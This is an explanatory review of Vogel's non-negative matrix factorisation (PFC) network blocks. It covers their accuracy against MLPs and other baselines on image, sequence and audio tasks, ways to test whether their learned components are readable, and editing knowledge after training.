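The MLP had one hidden layer and the PFC network had one block. Vogel tested both at widths of 300, 2,000 and 5,000, measured in hidden units for the MLP and basis vectors for the PFC block. He trained both networks with RMSprop to minimise squared error. He stopped training a PFC block once the loss on the validation images had not improved for 20 passes through the training images. The MLP used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and could have negative weights. Vogel also tried MLPs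 with non-negative weights but had difficulty training them.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the MLP and for the most readable kind of PFC block, which has non-negative weights and a reconstruction loss.

| Dataset | Width | MLP | PFC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 98.01 | 96.83 | −1.18 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 98.26 | 97.78 | −0.48 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 98.32 | 98.08 | −0.24 |
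| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 88.07 | 88.62 | +0.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,000 | 88.72 | 90.21 | +1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 88.85 | 90.67 | +1.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 51.59 | 53.25 | +1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 52.78 | 58.69 | +5.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 53.17 | 60.12 | +6.95 |

The block does worse than the MLP on MNIST at every width and better on the other two datasets. With 300 columns on MNIST, it makes 317 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, compared with 199 for the MLP. The block gains much more than the MLP from extra width. On CIFAR-10, going from 300 to 5,000 columns adds 6.9 points for the block and 1.6 for the MLP. This is a drawback for someone who wants to inspect the block's parts, because its advantage is smallest when there are few enough to look at.

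### What non-negativity and reconstruction cost

Vogel also trained blocks that could have negative weights (semi-NMF), blocks without the reconstruction loss, and blocks with neither restriction.

| Dataset | Width | Both restrictions | Non-negative weights only | Reconstruction loss only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 96.83 | 97.54 | 97.51 | 98.68 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 97.78 | 98.14 | 98.47 | 98.84 |
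| MNIST | 5,000 | 98.08 | 98.27 | 98.65 | 98.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 88.62 | 88.24 | 88.60 | 89.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,000 | 90.21 | 90.02 | 90.58 | 90.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 90.67 | 90.64 | 90.82 | 90.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 53.25 | 54.42 | 51.54 | 54.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 58.69 | 58.30 | 57.46 | 55.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 60.12 | 59.68 | 59.69 | 57.90 |

On MNIST, non-negativity lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the reconstruction loss lowers it by 0.2 to 1.2. With 300 columns, removing either restriction raises accuracy by about 0.7 points, and removing both raises it by 1.85. With both removed, the block makes 132 mistakes, compared with the MLP's 199. The block's lower accuracy on MNIST therefore seems to come from the restrictions that make it readable, not from computing the code by factorisation.

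The reconstruction loss has a different effect in wide blocks on the harder datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 2,000 or 5,000 columns, it improves accuracy in all eight comparisons, though some of the gains are tiny. One possible explanation is that a small block lacks room for both the parts that rebuild the image and the parts that separate the classes, while a large block has room for both and the loss reduces its overfitting. Vogel does not report training accuracies, which would help to test this.

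Non-negativity improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all six comparisons, by up to 2.5 points. Vogel writes that semi-NMF generally gives slightly better accuracy, but it does so in only 11 of the 18 comparisons, none of them on CIFAR-10.

The last column also helps explain the block's large lead over the MLP on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 columns and neither restriction, the block leads by 4.7 points, and adding both restrictions increases the lead by another 2.2. About two-thirds of the lead must therefore come from something other than the restrictions.

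### How much the comparison supports

The differences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at the larger widths are too big to come from the choice of test images. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.5 points for an accuracy near 60% and 0.3 points for one near 90%.

The 0.24-point gap on MNIST at width 5,000 is much less certain. It amounts to 24 images, as the block makes 192 mistakes and the MLP 168. The uncertainty depends on how many images only one of the two models gets wrong. If they share 100 of their mistakes, the block alone is wrong on 92 images and the MLP alone on 68. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of 92 + 68, or about 13 images, so a gap of 24 could be chance.

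This calculation ignores the variation between training runs, for which Vogel gives no figures. He says he usually ran each MLP three times and each PFC model once unless otherwise stated, but the table captions give five runs and three. The captions may be exceptions. Another of his experiments suggests that the variation matters. An MLP with 2,600 hidden units scored 97.91% on shuffled MNIST images, less than the 300-unit MLP in the first table. The optimiser, learning rate and weight decay were the same, so chance or some smaller detail of the set-up must have lowered its score by about 0.4 points.

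A bigger concern is tuning, which Vogel says he did little of because he had only one graphics card. His default learning rate was 0.0003 for PFC blocks and 0.0001 for MLPs, and he does not report trying other values for this comparison. In his continual-learning experiment, lowering the MLP's learning rate doubled its accuracy. Squared error is also an unusual loss for classification. Most people use cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and it is unclear which model the use of squared error favours.

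The two models have almost the same number of weights, but the block does much more computation. Vogel does not state how many repetitions it ran on these images, but even ten would take 20 times as many multiplications as the MLP's first layer. The repetitions also make the block a deep network whose layers share their weights, so an MLP with one hidden layer is not an obvious match. A better control would be an ordinary network that applies one set of weights repeatedly, or a deeper MLP with the same training time. Without such a control, the extra computation remains a plausible explanation for much of the block's lead on CIFAR-10.

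### Setting other baselines beside it

Vogel justifies the block by citing the limited accuracy of nearest neighbours and NMF, but he includes neither in his image comparison. Other researchers have published results on the same datasets, but they used different training procedures.

Xiao reports 85.4% for k-NN on Fashion-MNIST pixels, using the best of several settings. Ye and colleagues report 33.9% for plain k-NN on CIFAR-10. Published results for MNIST vary more. Satoh (2025), in *Applying non-negative matrix factorization with covariates to label matrix for classification*, measured 94.4%, while the dataset's website lists a 3.1% error (96.9% accuracy) for k-NN with Euclidean distance on unprocessed pixels. If the higher figure is right, the readable block with 300 columns is about as accurate as k-NN on MNIST. It is also far more compact, storing 300 columns instead of 60,000 images.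 It is clearly more accurate than k-NN on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Fully connected networks can do much better than Vogel's MLPs. Srivastava and colleagues reported errors of about 1% on MNIST in their 2014 paper on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. Lin, Memisevic and Konda reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2015 without convolution or altered copies of the training images. Their network had several layers, some of them narrow and linear, and they first trained it to reconstruct images without labels. Neither result is directly comparable with that of a single block, but they show that Vogel's claim that the block is competitive with MLPs applies only to MLPs with one hidden layer and little tuning.

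The readable PFC block compares better with other classifiers on Fashion-MNIST. In Xiao's benchmark of many standard classifiers, an MLP with 100 hidden units reached 87.1%. The best result was 89.7%, from a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by comparing inputs with selected training examples. The PFC block exceeds 89.7% with 2,000 or 5,000 columns.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
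|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on pixels | 94.4–96.9 | 85.4 | 33.9 |
| SVM, best Fashion-MNIST setting | 97.3 | 89.7 | – |
| Vogel's MLP, 5,000 units | 98.3 | 88.9 | 53.2 |
| Deeper fully connected networks | about 99 | – | about 70 |
| Readable PFC, 300 columns | 96.8 | 88.6 | 53.3 |
| Readable PFC, 5,000 columns | 98.1 | 90.7 | 60.1 |

Satoh also reports an NMF baseline that factorises inputs and labels jointly and infers the code from the image at test time. It scored only 66.4% on MNIST, but the method can probably do better. Satoh's own model had just ten basis vectors, one per class, and if the baseline had similarly few, more would probably help. The SVM in the same table scored 86.4%, whereas Xiao got between 96.6% and 97.3% from an SVM with the same kind of similarity measure, so a badly chosen setting can evidently lower a baseline's accuracy by ten points.

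A comparison between two other models in Satoh's study is more informative about non-negativity. Satoh's model, NMF-LAB, predicts the labels directly from the pixels as

$$Y \approx X\,\Theta A, \qquad X,\Theta \ge 0$$

where each column of $A$ is an image, and $\Theta$ and $X$ turn its pixels into class scores. It reached 69.1%. Logistic regression, which is also linear in the pixels but allows negative weights, reached 92.1%. In NMF-LAB, a lit pixel can add evidence for a class but cannot count against one, and digits share so many pixels that this is a serious handicap.

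The PFC block also has non-negative weights, but they lower its MNIST accuracy by at most about one point, probably because of how the block searches for its code. When two parts overlap, using one to account for a pixel leaves less of that pixel for the other, so the other's code entry falls. A lit pixel can therefore lower a class's score by favouring a competing part, even though no weight is negative.

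Satoh also replaced the pixels in $A$ with similarities to all 60,000 training images. This raised accuracy to 96.0%, but the resulting model is a weighted vote of those images and no longer assigns a weight to each pixel.

Among the methods with learned parts discussed so far, the supervised dictionaries of Mairal and colleagues have the lowest error on MNIST, at 0.54%. The best PFC block in Vogel's tables has an error of 1.12%. Both methods allow negative weights.

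### Two blocks in a row

The residual network passes the first block's residual to a second block. Vogel trained it with non-negative weights and both losses. The table gives its accuracy, with the difference from a single block of the same width in brackets.

| Width | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.81 (+0.98) | 88.92 (+0.30) | 54.00 (+0.75) |
| 2,000 | 98.30 (+0.52) | 89.89 (−0.32) | 56.26 (−2.43) |
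| 5,000 | 98.09 (+0.01) | 90.08 (−0.59) | 58.15 (−1.97) |

The second block raises accuracy on all three datasets at width 300 and on MNIST at width 2,000. It roughly triples the number of weights, so these gains may simply come from the network's larger size. At width 5,000 it makes no difference on MNIST, and at widths 2,000 and 5,000 it lowers accuracy on the other two datasets. Each result appears to come from a single run.

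Vogel tested whether two blocks can train together without difficulty, and expected them to be about as accurate as one. The results largely confirm this. They give little sign that stacking blocks improves accuracy, which is the main reason to stack layers in ordinary networks. He also describes the network as competitive with corresponding MLPs, but reports no results for a two-layer or residual MLP.

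### Sequences without backpropagation

Vogel's first two sequence experiments trained the factorised recurrent network by alternating NMF updates, with no backpropagation at all.

The easier task was to memorise a pattern of 25 symbols. The network saw the pattern eight times in a row and had to predict each next symbol. With about 100 columns or more, training consistently reached an almost exact fit. With fewer, it often needed several attempts, although it sometimes succeeded with only 25 columns. After seeing 15 symbols, a trained network with 100 columns generated the next 50 correctly, with a little noise. The task had no unseen data, so it tests only whether the updates can learn a rule that spans several steps.

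The copy task is harder because every sequence is new. The network receives ten random symbols, then a number of blank steps, then ten prompts, during which it must output the original symbols in order. With five blank steps, it must hold each symbol for 15 steps.

The factorised network had 1,024 columns and ran 100 repetitions per step. With five blank steps and non-negative weights, most training runs reached perfect accuracy. With ten, Vogel needed several runs to get a perfect one, and with 15, accuracy was no better than chance. When he allowed negative weights, the network never did better than chance. This is one of the few results in the paper where success depended on non-negativity.

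A standard recurrent network of the same size, trained with backpropagation through time, reached perfect accuracy with up to about 15 blank steps. When Vogel blocked the gradients between steps, the network could not reach perfect accuracy with any number of blank steps.

The factorised network therefore did better when gradients could not flow between steps, and the standard network did better with its usual training. Vogel writes in his introduction that the factorised network was competitive or better on every sequence task when both networks used backpropagation through time. However, he reports the factorised network's copy task results only with NMF updates, so the claim is unsupported for that task.

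### MNIST one column at a time

In sequential MNIST, the network receives a digit as 28 columns of pixels and classifies it after the last column. Vogel trained both kinds of network by backpropagation, with and without passing gradients between steps. The factorised network used a reconstruction loss, and both networks had the same learning rate.

| Network | State size | With gradients through time | Without |
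|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, non-negative weights | 512 | 98.56 | 77.43 |
| Factorised, non-negative weights | 2,048 | 98.66 | 75.81 |
| Factorised, semi-NMF | 512 | 98.16 | 96.23 |
| Factorised, semi-NMF | 2,048 | 99.00 | 97.16 |
| Standard | 512 | 97.94 | 83.33 |
| Standard | 2,048 | 98.66 | 94.06 |

With gradients through time, non-negative weights do not reduce accuracy at the smaller size and reduce it by 0.3 points at the larger. The readable factorised network matches the standard one at size 2,048 and is 0.6 points better at size 512. Vogel does not mention averaging, so these are presumably single runs, and differences this small are weak evidence of which network is better.

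The factorised network of size 512 makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the 300-column single block that received the whole image at once (144 instead of 317), with about 18% more weights (281,600). It also does better than the readable block with 5,000 columns. A likely reason is that it applies the same parts to every column of the image, much as a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, although it also runs 280 repetitions per image.

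Without gradients through time, semi-NMF loses about two points of accuracy, while the non-negative version loses more than 20, and a larger state does not help. Vogel does not know why. Blocking the gradients would save memory, but for now it reduces accuracy too much on a task like this if the weights must be non-negative.

### Separating vocals from music

Source separation seems well suited to a factorised model, because a recording is a sum of its sources. MUSDB18 contains 150 songs with separate tracks for vocals, drums, bass and everything else. Vogel mixed these tracks and trained both recurrent networks to recover the vocals, using 100 songs for training and 50 for testing. The inputs were spectrograms covering frequencies up to about 7.5 kHz. During training, he drew the tracks from unrelated moments and varied their loudness between half and double, so the networks trained on many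 different mixtures.

The factorised network had an average test loss of 0.00250 over three runs, about a third lower than the standard network's 0.00366. Both had a state of size 1,024 and were trained with gradients through time.

This is a substantial difference, but it comes from a version of the network with negative weights and no reconstruction loss, so it doesn't show how accurate the readable version would be. The factorised network also used a learning rate of 0.0005, while the standard one used 0.0001. Vogel notes that both networks seemed to underfit, since the training loss was about as high as the validation loss, and that both fall well below the state of the art.

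The loss is also hard to interpret as sound quality because it measures squared error in the spectrogram, which loud passages dominate. Researchers usually report a signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the energy of the true vocals with the energy of the errors in the estimate. Without that ratio, readers cannot compare these networks with published separation systems.

### Convolutional networks made of NMF layers

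Nouri and colleagues tested NMF in a more powerful architecture. Their convolutional NMF layer slides a set of non-negative parts across the image and infers a code for each patch. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, each with roughly 150,000 to 170,000 weights, and trained each one from five random starts. Unlike Vogel, they enlarged the training set with mirrored, cropped and recoloured images, and combined cross-entropy with squared error.

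| Network | Without mixing layers | With mixing layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Convolutional NMF | 81.5 | 85.1 |

The large improvement over Vogel's 60.12% comes mainly from the convolutional design and the extra training images, since the ordinary convolutional network improves just as much. Without mixing layers, it seems safest to call the two kinds of network tied. The abstract states that NMF networks do not match ordinary ones of similar size, but NMF is half a point ahead in these figures. Error rates elsewhere in the paper correspond to higher accuracies, 82.8% and 83.3%, with the same half-point gap.

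The NMF layers reach this accuracy only when trained with labels. When Nouri and colleagues trained a similar network's NMF layers only to reconstruct their inputs, accuracy was 32%, slightly below plain k-NN on pixels. They attribute this to the three-pixel problem recurring at every layer.

A mixing layer, or 1×1 convolution, forms weighted sums of the entries in the code at one position, and the weights can be negative. Suppose the weights for two parts are 1 and −1. If their entries are 0.8 and 0.5, the output is 0.3. If the entries are 0.5 and 0.8, the output is −0.3, which relu turns into zero. The next layer then receives no sign of the first part, even though that part was present in the image.

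This subtraction helps classification but makes it harder to read the network as a sum of parts. Each layer's code still rebuilds that layer's input by addition, but the second layer rebuilds the mixed signals, not the original parts. Because some first-layer parts count negatively in the mix, adding up their pictures no longer shows what a second-layer part represents. Even the NMF networks without mixing layers are not purely additive, because batch normalisation after their early layers subtracts an average from each feature.

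Mixing layers add 2.2 points of accuracy to the ordinary network and 3.6 to the NMF network. Nouri and colleagues also trained 100 variants that differed in size and in the share of weights in the mixing layers. A larger share did not systematically improve accuracy, so the NMF layers also contribute. However, the deeper parts of the most accurate network are harder to read.

### Replications and larger tests

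As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated Vogel's results or tested the PFC block on a larger dataset. A search of preprints for the block's name returns only his paper. Unrolled factorisation has a long history, though, so someone may have tested the same computation under another name.

Related designs have been used in more demanding settings. *Factorizer* (2022) uses NMF in a network that outlines structures in medical scans. NMF replaces self-attention, the operation that lets distant parts of an input influence each other. The network sets negative activations to zero, factorises the result, and passes it to an MLP. This shows that NMF can work as a component of a larger network, but the MLP makes the predictions much harder to trace back to parts. *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) factorises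 radar images into several successive matrices to recognise targets. It tests deep NMF in a new field but doesn't directly show whether a PFC block can replace an MLP.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Someone who repeats the comparison, or reads a similar one, should look for the following:

- **Equal tuning.** Give each model the same number of trials to choose its learning rate, loss and regularisation, and choose them on validation data.
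- **Repeated runs.** Train each model at least five times and report the spread. For a small gap, also count the test images that only one of the models gets wrong.
- **Matched computation.** Report training time, multiplications per prediction and the number of repetitions, as well as the number of weights. Include a deeper MLP or a weight-sharing network that uses as much computation as the block.
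- **Readable baselines.** Run k-NN, logistic regression and a classifier on ordinary NMF codes on the same inputs.
- **The version people will read.** Report accuracy and reconstruction error for the block with non-negative weights, at a width small enough to inspect.
- **Inputs that break the assumptions.** Include a task in which brightness or loudness determines the class, because the block cannot learn it at any width.

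## Checking whether the learned components can be read

The non-negative weights and reconstruction loss of the readable PFC block lower its accuracy on MNIST somewhat, so it matters whether they make its columns readable. The evidence that learned parts are readable is often a figure showing a few of them. More demanding tests exist, and some require little more than retraining a small model.

### Tests with and without people

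Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that most evaluations rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sort more rigorous tests by who takes part and what they do:

- **Experts on a real task.** Doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, for example. One comparison should be with explanations written by other people.
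- **Lay people on a simplified task.** This is cheaper, and suits general questions such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure.
- **No people.** The researcher measures a stand-in for readability, such as how many weights are non-zero.

A stand-in measure of readability is useful only if people find models that score well on it easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend using one mainly after experiments with people have validated it, though they also accept it for methods that are not yet mature. Even a sensible measure may not allow comparisons between different kinds of model, such as one that uses few features and one that uses few prototypes.

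The case for the PFC block is mostly of the third kind. Vogel keeps the non-negative weights and the reconstruction loss in most experiments because both may improve interpretability, but he has not tested this with people. That is reasonable for work he calls preliminary, but it means the central claim depends on an assumption about NMF.

### Looking, refitting, removing and forecasting

Looking at the columns is the obvious first test. It can quickly expose a failure, because nobody can name a column that looks like random noise. A column that looks meaningful is much weaker evidence of readability, since people readily find meaning in pictures. The picture also shows only the input half of a column. A reader also needs the label half, which shows which classes the column supports, and some examples of inputs that use the column strongly.

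The intrusion test makes inspection by eye more objective. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of word lists. They showed people the five most probable words of a topic and one word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the intruder. Models that predicted unseen text better sometimes had topics that made less sense to people. For an image model, the test could consist of four images that use a column strongly and one that doesn't use it.

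Refitting from other random starts shows which columns depend on chance. The matching procedure described for NMF also works for a PFC block, but it should include the label halves. Dividing both halves of each column by the length of the input half puts the columns on a common scale. If the same picture appears in two runs with different label weights, the picture alone does not determine what the column does. A column that appears in only one run can still correctly describe how that model works, but it is poor evidence about the data.

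Removing a column tests whether a reader has understood its role, provided the reader writes down the expected effect first. If a column seems to represent the top bar of a 5, removing it should lower accuracy on 5s and have little effect on most 0s. As a control, the reader can remove other columns that the model uses about as much.

Deleting a hidden unit from an MLP with one hidden layer leaves the other units unchanged, but removing a column from a PFC block starts a new search for the code, and the entries for the remaining columns change to compensate. The toy block with the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) gives the image (1,1) the code (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so the first column contributes 0.33 to the score for "one lit". Without that column, the only exact code uses (1,1) alone. The score for "one lit" then falls from 0.67 to 0, twice the column's own contribution, and the score for "both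 lit" rises from 1.33 to 2. Removing one of two nearly identical columns, however, may change nothing even if the model relies on what they represent. The effect of removal is therefore worth measuring twice, once with the other code entries held fixed and once with a new search.

Finally, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and says what the model will predict, whether or not that prediction is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who use this term, count the intrusion test as a form of forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

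The most direct test of whether someone understands a model is whether they can predict its outputs. But if a digit classifier is 95% accurate, a person who ignores the explanation and names the digit will predict its output correctly about 95% of the time. The test therefore needs many images that the model gets wrong, and a comparison group that sees no explanation. Even if an explanation improves people's predictions, it may not describe the model's mechanism, since an inaccurate summary can also help people guess the output.

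### The balance between the two losses

Vogel's most informative pictures come from a block with only 100 columns, few enough to display together. He trained it on MNIST with the loss

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{classification}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

so a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the labels. The table combines the accuracies and descriptions that Vogel gives for three settings.

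| $\lambda$ | Test accuracy | Appearance of the columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96.21% | Some resemble digits, but they look noisy |
| 0.5 | 95.21% | Digits or parts of digits |
| 0.1 | 85.94% | More localised parts |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and moving from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 927. These are apparently single runs, so the smaller difference could be partly due to chance in training, but the larger one is too big to explain that way.

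The labels have a strong influence even at the lowest setting, $\lambda = 0.1$. If each loss is averaged over its own entries, one label entry counts as much as about 9 pixels at this setting, compared with 706 at $\lambda = 0.9$.

Accuracy probably falls because many digits share a short curved stroke, whereas a column that resembles a whole 3 is direct evidence for the class "3". A block with whole-digit columns therefore works rather like LVQ, and one with stroke columns works more like ordinary NMF.

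The accuracy lost by choosing readable columns therefore depends on which columns count as readable. Moving from the noisy columns to cleaner ones lowers accuracy by about one point if whole digits are good enough, and by about ten if the reader wants reusable parts, which are the usual argument for NMF. Vogel judged the columns by eye. An intrusion test on the three sets would show whether other people find the local parts or the whole digits easier to understand.

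### A digit model looks at clothing

A poor reconstruction might warn a user that an input is unlike the model's training data. Vogel tested this idea with the 100-column block at $\lambda = 0.5$. Many of its reconstructions of new digits resembled the originals, although some were less recognisable. Its reconstructions of Fashion-MNIST images looked less like the inputs, as one would expect from a model that can only combine pieces of digits.

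The evidence consists of one batch of pictures for each dataset. Vogel does not report reconstruction errors or how often those errors would have identified the clothing. To measure this, one could choose an error threshold that flags 5% of new digits and count how many clothing images exceed it. A threshold high enough to accept the less recognisable digits may also accept some clothing.

Brightness also needs to be controlled. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel value is about 0.13 in MNIST and 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST, so a program that only added up the pixels would detect many of the clothing images. The PFC block's squared error has the same bias. The code scales with brightness, so doubling an image's brightness quadruples the error. Dividing the error by the image's squared length removes this effect.

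A more flexible set of parts also makes reconstruction error less useful as a warning. The toy basis (1,0) and (0,1) reconstructs every two-pixel image perfectly, so its error is zero even for unusual images. Small local parts can be combined into more shapes than whole digits can, which suggests that the block trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ would give weaker warnings than the one Vogel tested. Blocks with thousands of columns may have the same problem.

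Research on other models gives reason for caution. In 2019, Dong Gong and colleagues noted that autoencoders sometimes generalise so well that they reconstruct anomalies accurately and so miss them. To fix this, they made the autoencoder rebuild each input from a limited memory of normal examples, which is close to using prototypes. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem with models that estimate how probable an image is. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST assigned higher probabilities to digits than to clothing. Probability is not reconstruction error, but the result makes the reverse of Vogel's experiment worth running, because a block trained on clothing might reconstruct a dim, simple digit quite well.

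### A sequence with a known answer

The best evidence that factorised weights can be read comes from the recurrent network that memorised a repeating 25-step pattern of four symbols. The pattern runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, then nine 3s, a 1, five 2s, and finally 1, 3, 2, 1. The current symbol is often not enough to predict the next one. During the run of 3s, for example, the next symbol depends on how many 3s have already passed.

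A simple machine with 25 states, one for each position, can solve the task, so a reader knows in advance what the weights could look like. Each column should link one position to the next. Vogel trained networks with state sizes from 25 to 500, with no penalty to encourage sparsity. At every size, successful runs used only 25 columns, and the rest shrank towards zero. In each of those 25 columns, the part that describes the previous state was close to a single 1 among zeros.

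The last column of the smallest network shows how to read a transition:

| Part of the column | Position of the 1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Previous state | First entry | The first column was active one step earlier |
| Current input | Second entry | The current symbol is 1 |
| Predicted output | Third entry | The next symbol is 2 |

Activating this column puts a 1 in the last entry of the new state. Only the third column has a 1 in that entry of its previous-state part, so it becomes active next. A reader can recover the whole pattern by following these links from column to column.

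The links are necessary because a 1 comes before a 2 at two places in the pattern, once near the start and once after the nine 3s. The symbols in the last column fit both places, so the reader has to look at the first column to tell which one they represent. If the first column's current symbol is 1, the transition is the early one, and if it is 3, the later one.

Vogel explains the sparsity informally. If a column's previous-state part contains two positive entries, using that column implies that two columns were active one step earlier, and the network has to account for both of them in terms of the step before that. Having one active column per step avoids this chain of extra explanations. Vogel does not prove that training must find such a solution, and it did not always do so. In one run with a state size of 50, the error settled at 0.112, which is too large for the columns to be a correct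 account of the pattern. The larger networks brought the error below about 0.0000001. Vogel did not try to tune the training for small networks.

This is much stronger evidence than a recognisable picture because the correct answer was known, so the reading could have turned out to be wrong. A part of a face that looks roughly like a mouth is easy to accept. Here, exactly five of the 25 active columns must have 1 as their current symbol. Of those five, one must predict 0, one must predict 1, two must predict 2 and one must predict 3. A single wrong link would break the cycle. The experiment also tests refitting, because networks of different sizes learned the same number of nearly one-to-one transitions. Pearce and colleagues recovered a secret image from a bilinear network, and their result was convincing for similar reasons.

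This sequence is an easier test than natural data because it has no noise, an exact factorisation exists, and only one column needs to be active at a time. The trained network is therefore close to a lookup table of 25 transitions. It does not have to combine parts, although NMF is supposed to make such combinations readable. A harder test would present two known patterns at once and check whether the columns for each one remained separate.

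Memorising the pattern needed no backpropagation, but the block's accuracy results come from recurrent networks that were trained with it to classify digits and separate vocals. Vogel does not show columns from those networks. He also does not show the weights of a standard recurrent network trained on the repeating pattern, so the experiment does not establish how much less readable that network would have been.

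### People who see nearest examples

Studies of examples and prototypes usually test whether an explanation helps people notice the model's mistakes. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary neural network first chose the ten most likely species. A second network then compared the photograph with the nearest training image of each species and adjusted the ranking. The combined system was 88.59% accurate.

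The researchers recruited 60 non-experts from their own institution. Each person saw 30 photographs, one at a time, with the predicted species and five training images, and decided whether the prediction was right. The photographs came from a pool of 300 correct and 300 incorrect predictions. One group saw five training images of the predicted species, while the other saw one from each of the five most likely species.

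| | Predicted species only | Five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Correct decisions | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |

People who saw only examples of the predicted species did little better than chance because they accepted most of the wrong predictions. The examples looked like the photograph, and people weren't shown that another species looked even more like it. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same kind of display in which people accepted 81.5% of wrong bird predictions. Showing only the neighbours that agree with a k-NN prediction could mislead people in the same way.

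Adding rival species more than doubled the share of mistakes that people caught, but it also made them doubt more of the correct answers. The ten-point improvement depends on the model having misclassified about half of the images. In ordinary use, only 11.41% of its predictions would be wrong. If people behaved the same way, they would make the right decision 83.2% of the time when shown only the predicted species, and 76.3% when shown the five most likely. Accepting every prediction would be the right decision 88.59% of the time. The rival examples would be worth showing only if accepting a wrong prediction were at least three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. These figures are rough estimates, because people might also become less suspicious if they saw fewer mistakes.

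Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the human studies to dog breeds in *Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*. They report that examples from several likely classes improved decisions there too.

The results for learned prototypes are less encouraging. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and one other prototype network, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and did not help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity can differ from a person's.

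None of these results transfers directly to NMF. A bird photograph shows a complete object that people already know how to compare, whereas an NMF explanation is a list of parts and their amounts. The closest evidence is Parekh and colleagues' listening test, but their listeners did not have to predict the classifier's output or find its mistakes.

### Tests that the factorised blocks have not had

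Vogel inspected the columns of image blocks and of one kind of recurrent network. He reports a loose comparison between refitted models only for the repeating-sequence task, and he did not match the columns numerically. He gives no such comparison for the digit-like columns, so we don't know how many of them would reappear after another random start.

Vogel also did not run the removal test, which would use a column's appearance to predict the effect of deleting it. He once set about 800 neighbouring columns to zero to undo training on mislabelled images, but he chose them by when they had been trained. The recurrent network would be a good place to start. If the reading of its last column is right, the network without that column should follow the pattern up to one particular step and then fail.

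No published study seems to have asked people to use a PFC block's explanations, predict its outputs or spot an intruder among the images that activate a column. These experiments would take more effort than the other tests, but Nguyen and colleagues found a ten-point difference with just 60 participants. For the 100-column digit block, the refitting test requires training a small model ten times, and the removal test requires running the test set 100 times, once with each column removed.

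Wide blocks take a long time to check. At ten seconds per column, a person can look through 100 columns in 17 minutes, but the 5,000 columns of Vogel's most accurate readable blocks would take almost 14 hours.

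## Adding and removing knowledge after training

If each column of a PFC block holds a recognisable piece of what the model has learned, adding columns should add knowledge and deleting them should remove it. Vogel tested both ideas on MNIST, and his largest gains over an MLP came in the tests of adding knowledge.

### What an edit changes in each model

A k-NN predictor is easy to edit because it stores its knowledge as a list of cases. One can add a case at any time, and deleting one gives exactly the predictor that would have existed without it. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to a neural network with frozen weights. After each new pair of digits, the system stores five example images per digit, eventually 50, and uses them as context for its predictions.

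In an MLP, a training image that has 150 non-black pixels and activates 300 hidden units changes 45,000 weights in the first layer alone. The next image changes many of the same weights again, so deleting a few weights can't remove the first image's effect.

The same overlap causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new rapidly loses what it learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not. Forgetting occurs even in a network with enough capacity to learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

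Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. *ERASER* (2023) calls a method exact if it produces the same model as retraining without those examples, and approximate otherwise. Deleting a case from a k-NN model is exact unlearning by this definition.

The PFC block falls between k-NN and the MLP. A column that the search does not use for an image gets no gradient from that image. But digits share strokes, so an image of an 8 can still change columns that the block learned from 0s.

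### A moving band of trainable columns

Vogel's sliding-window optimiser stops later images from changing earlier columns. At the start of training, only a narrow band of columns at the left of each weight matrix can change. After every update, the band moves slightly to the right, often by a fraction of a column. Columns it has passed keep their values, and columns ahead of it stay at their small random starting values. The limit applies only to learning, so the search for a code can still use every column.

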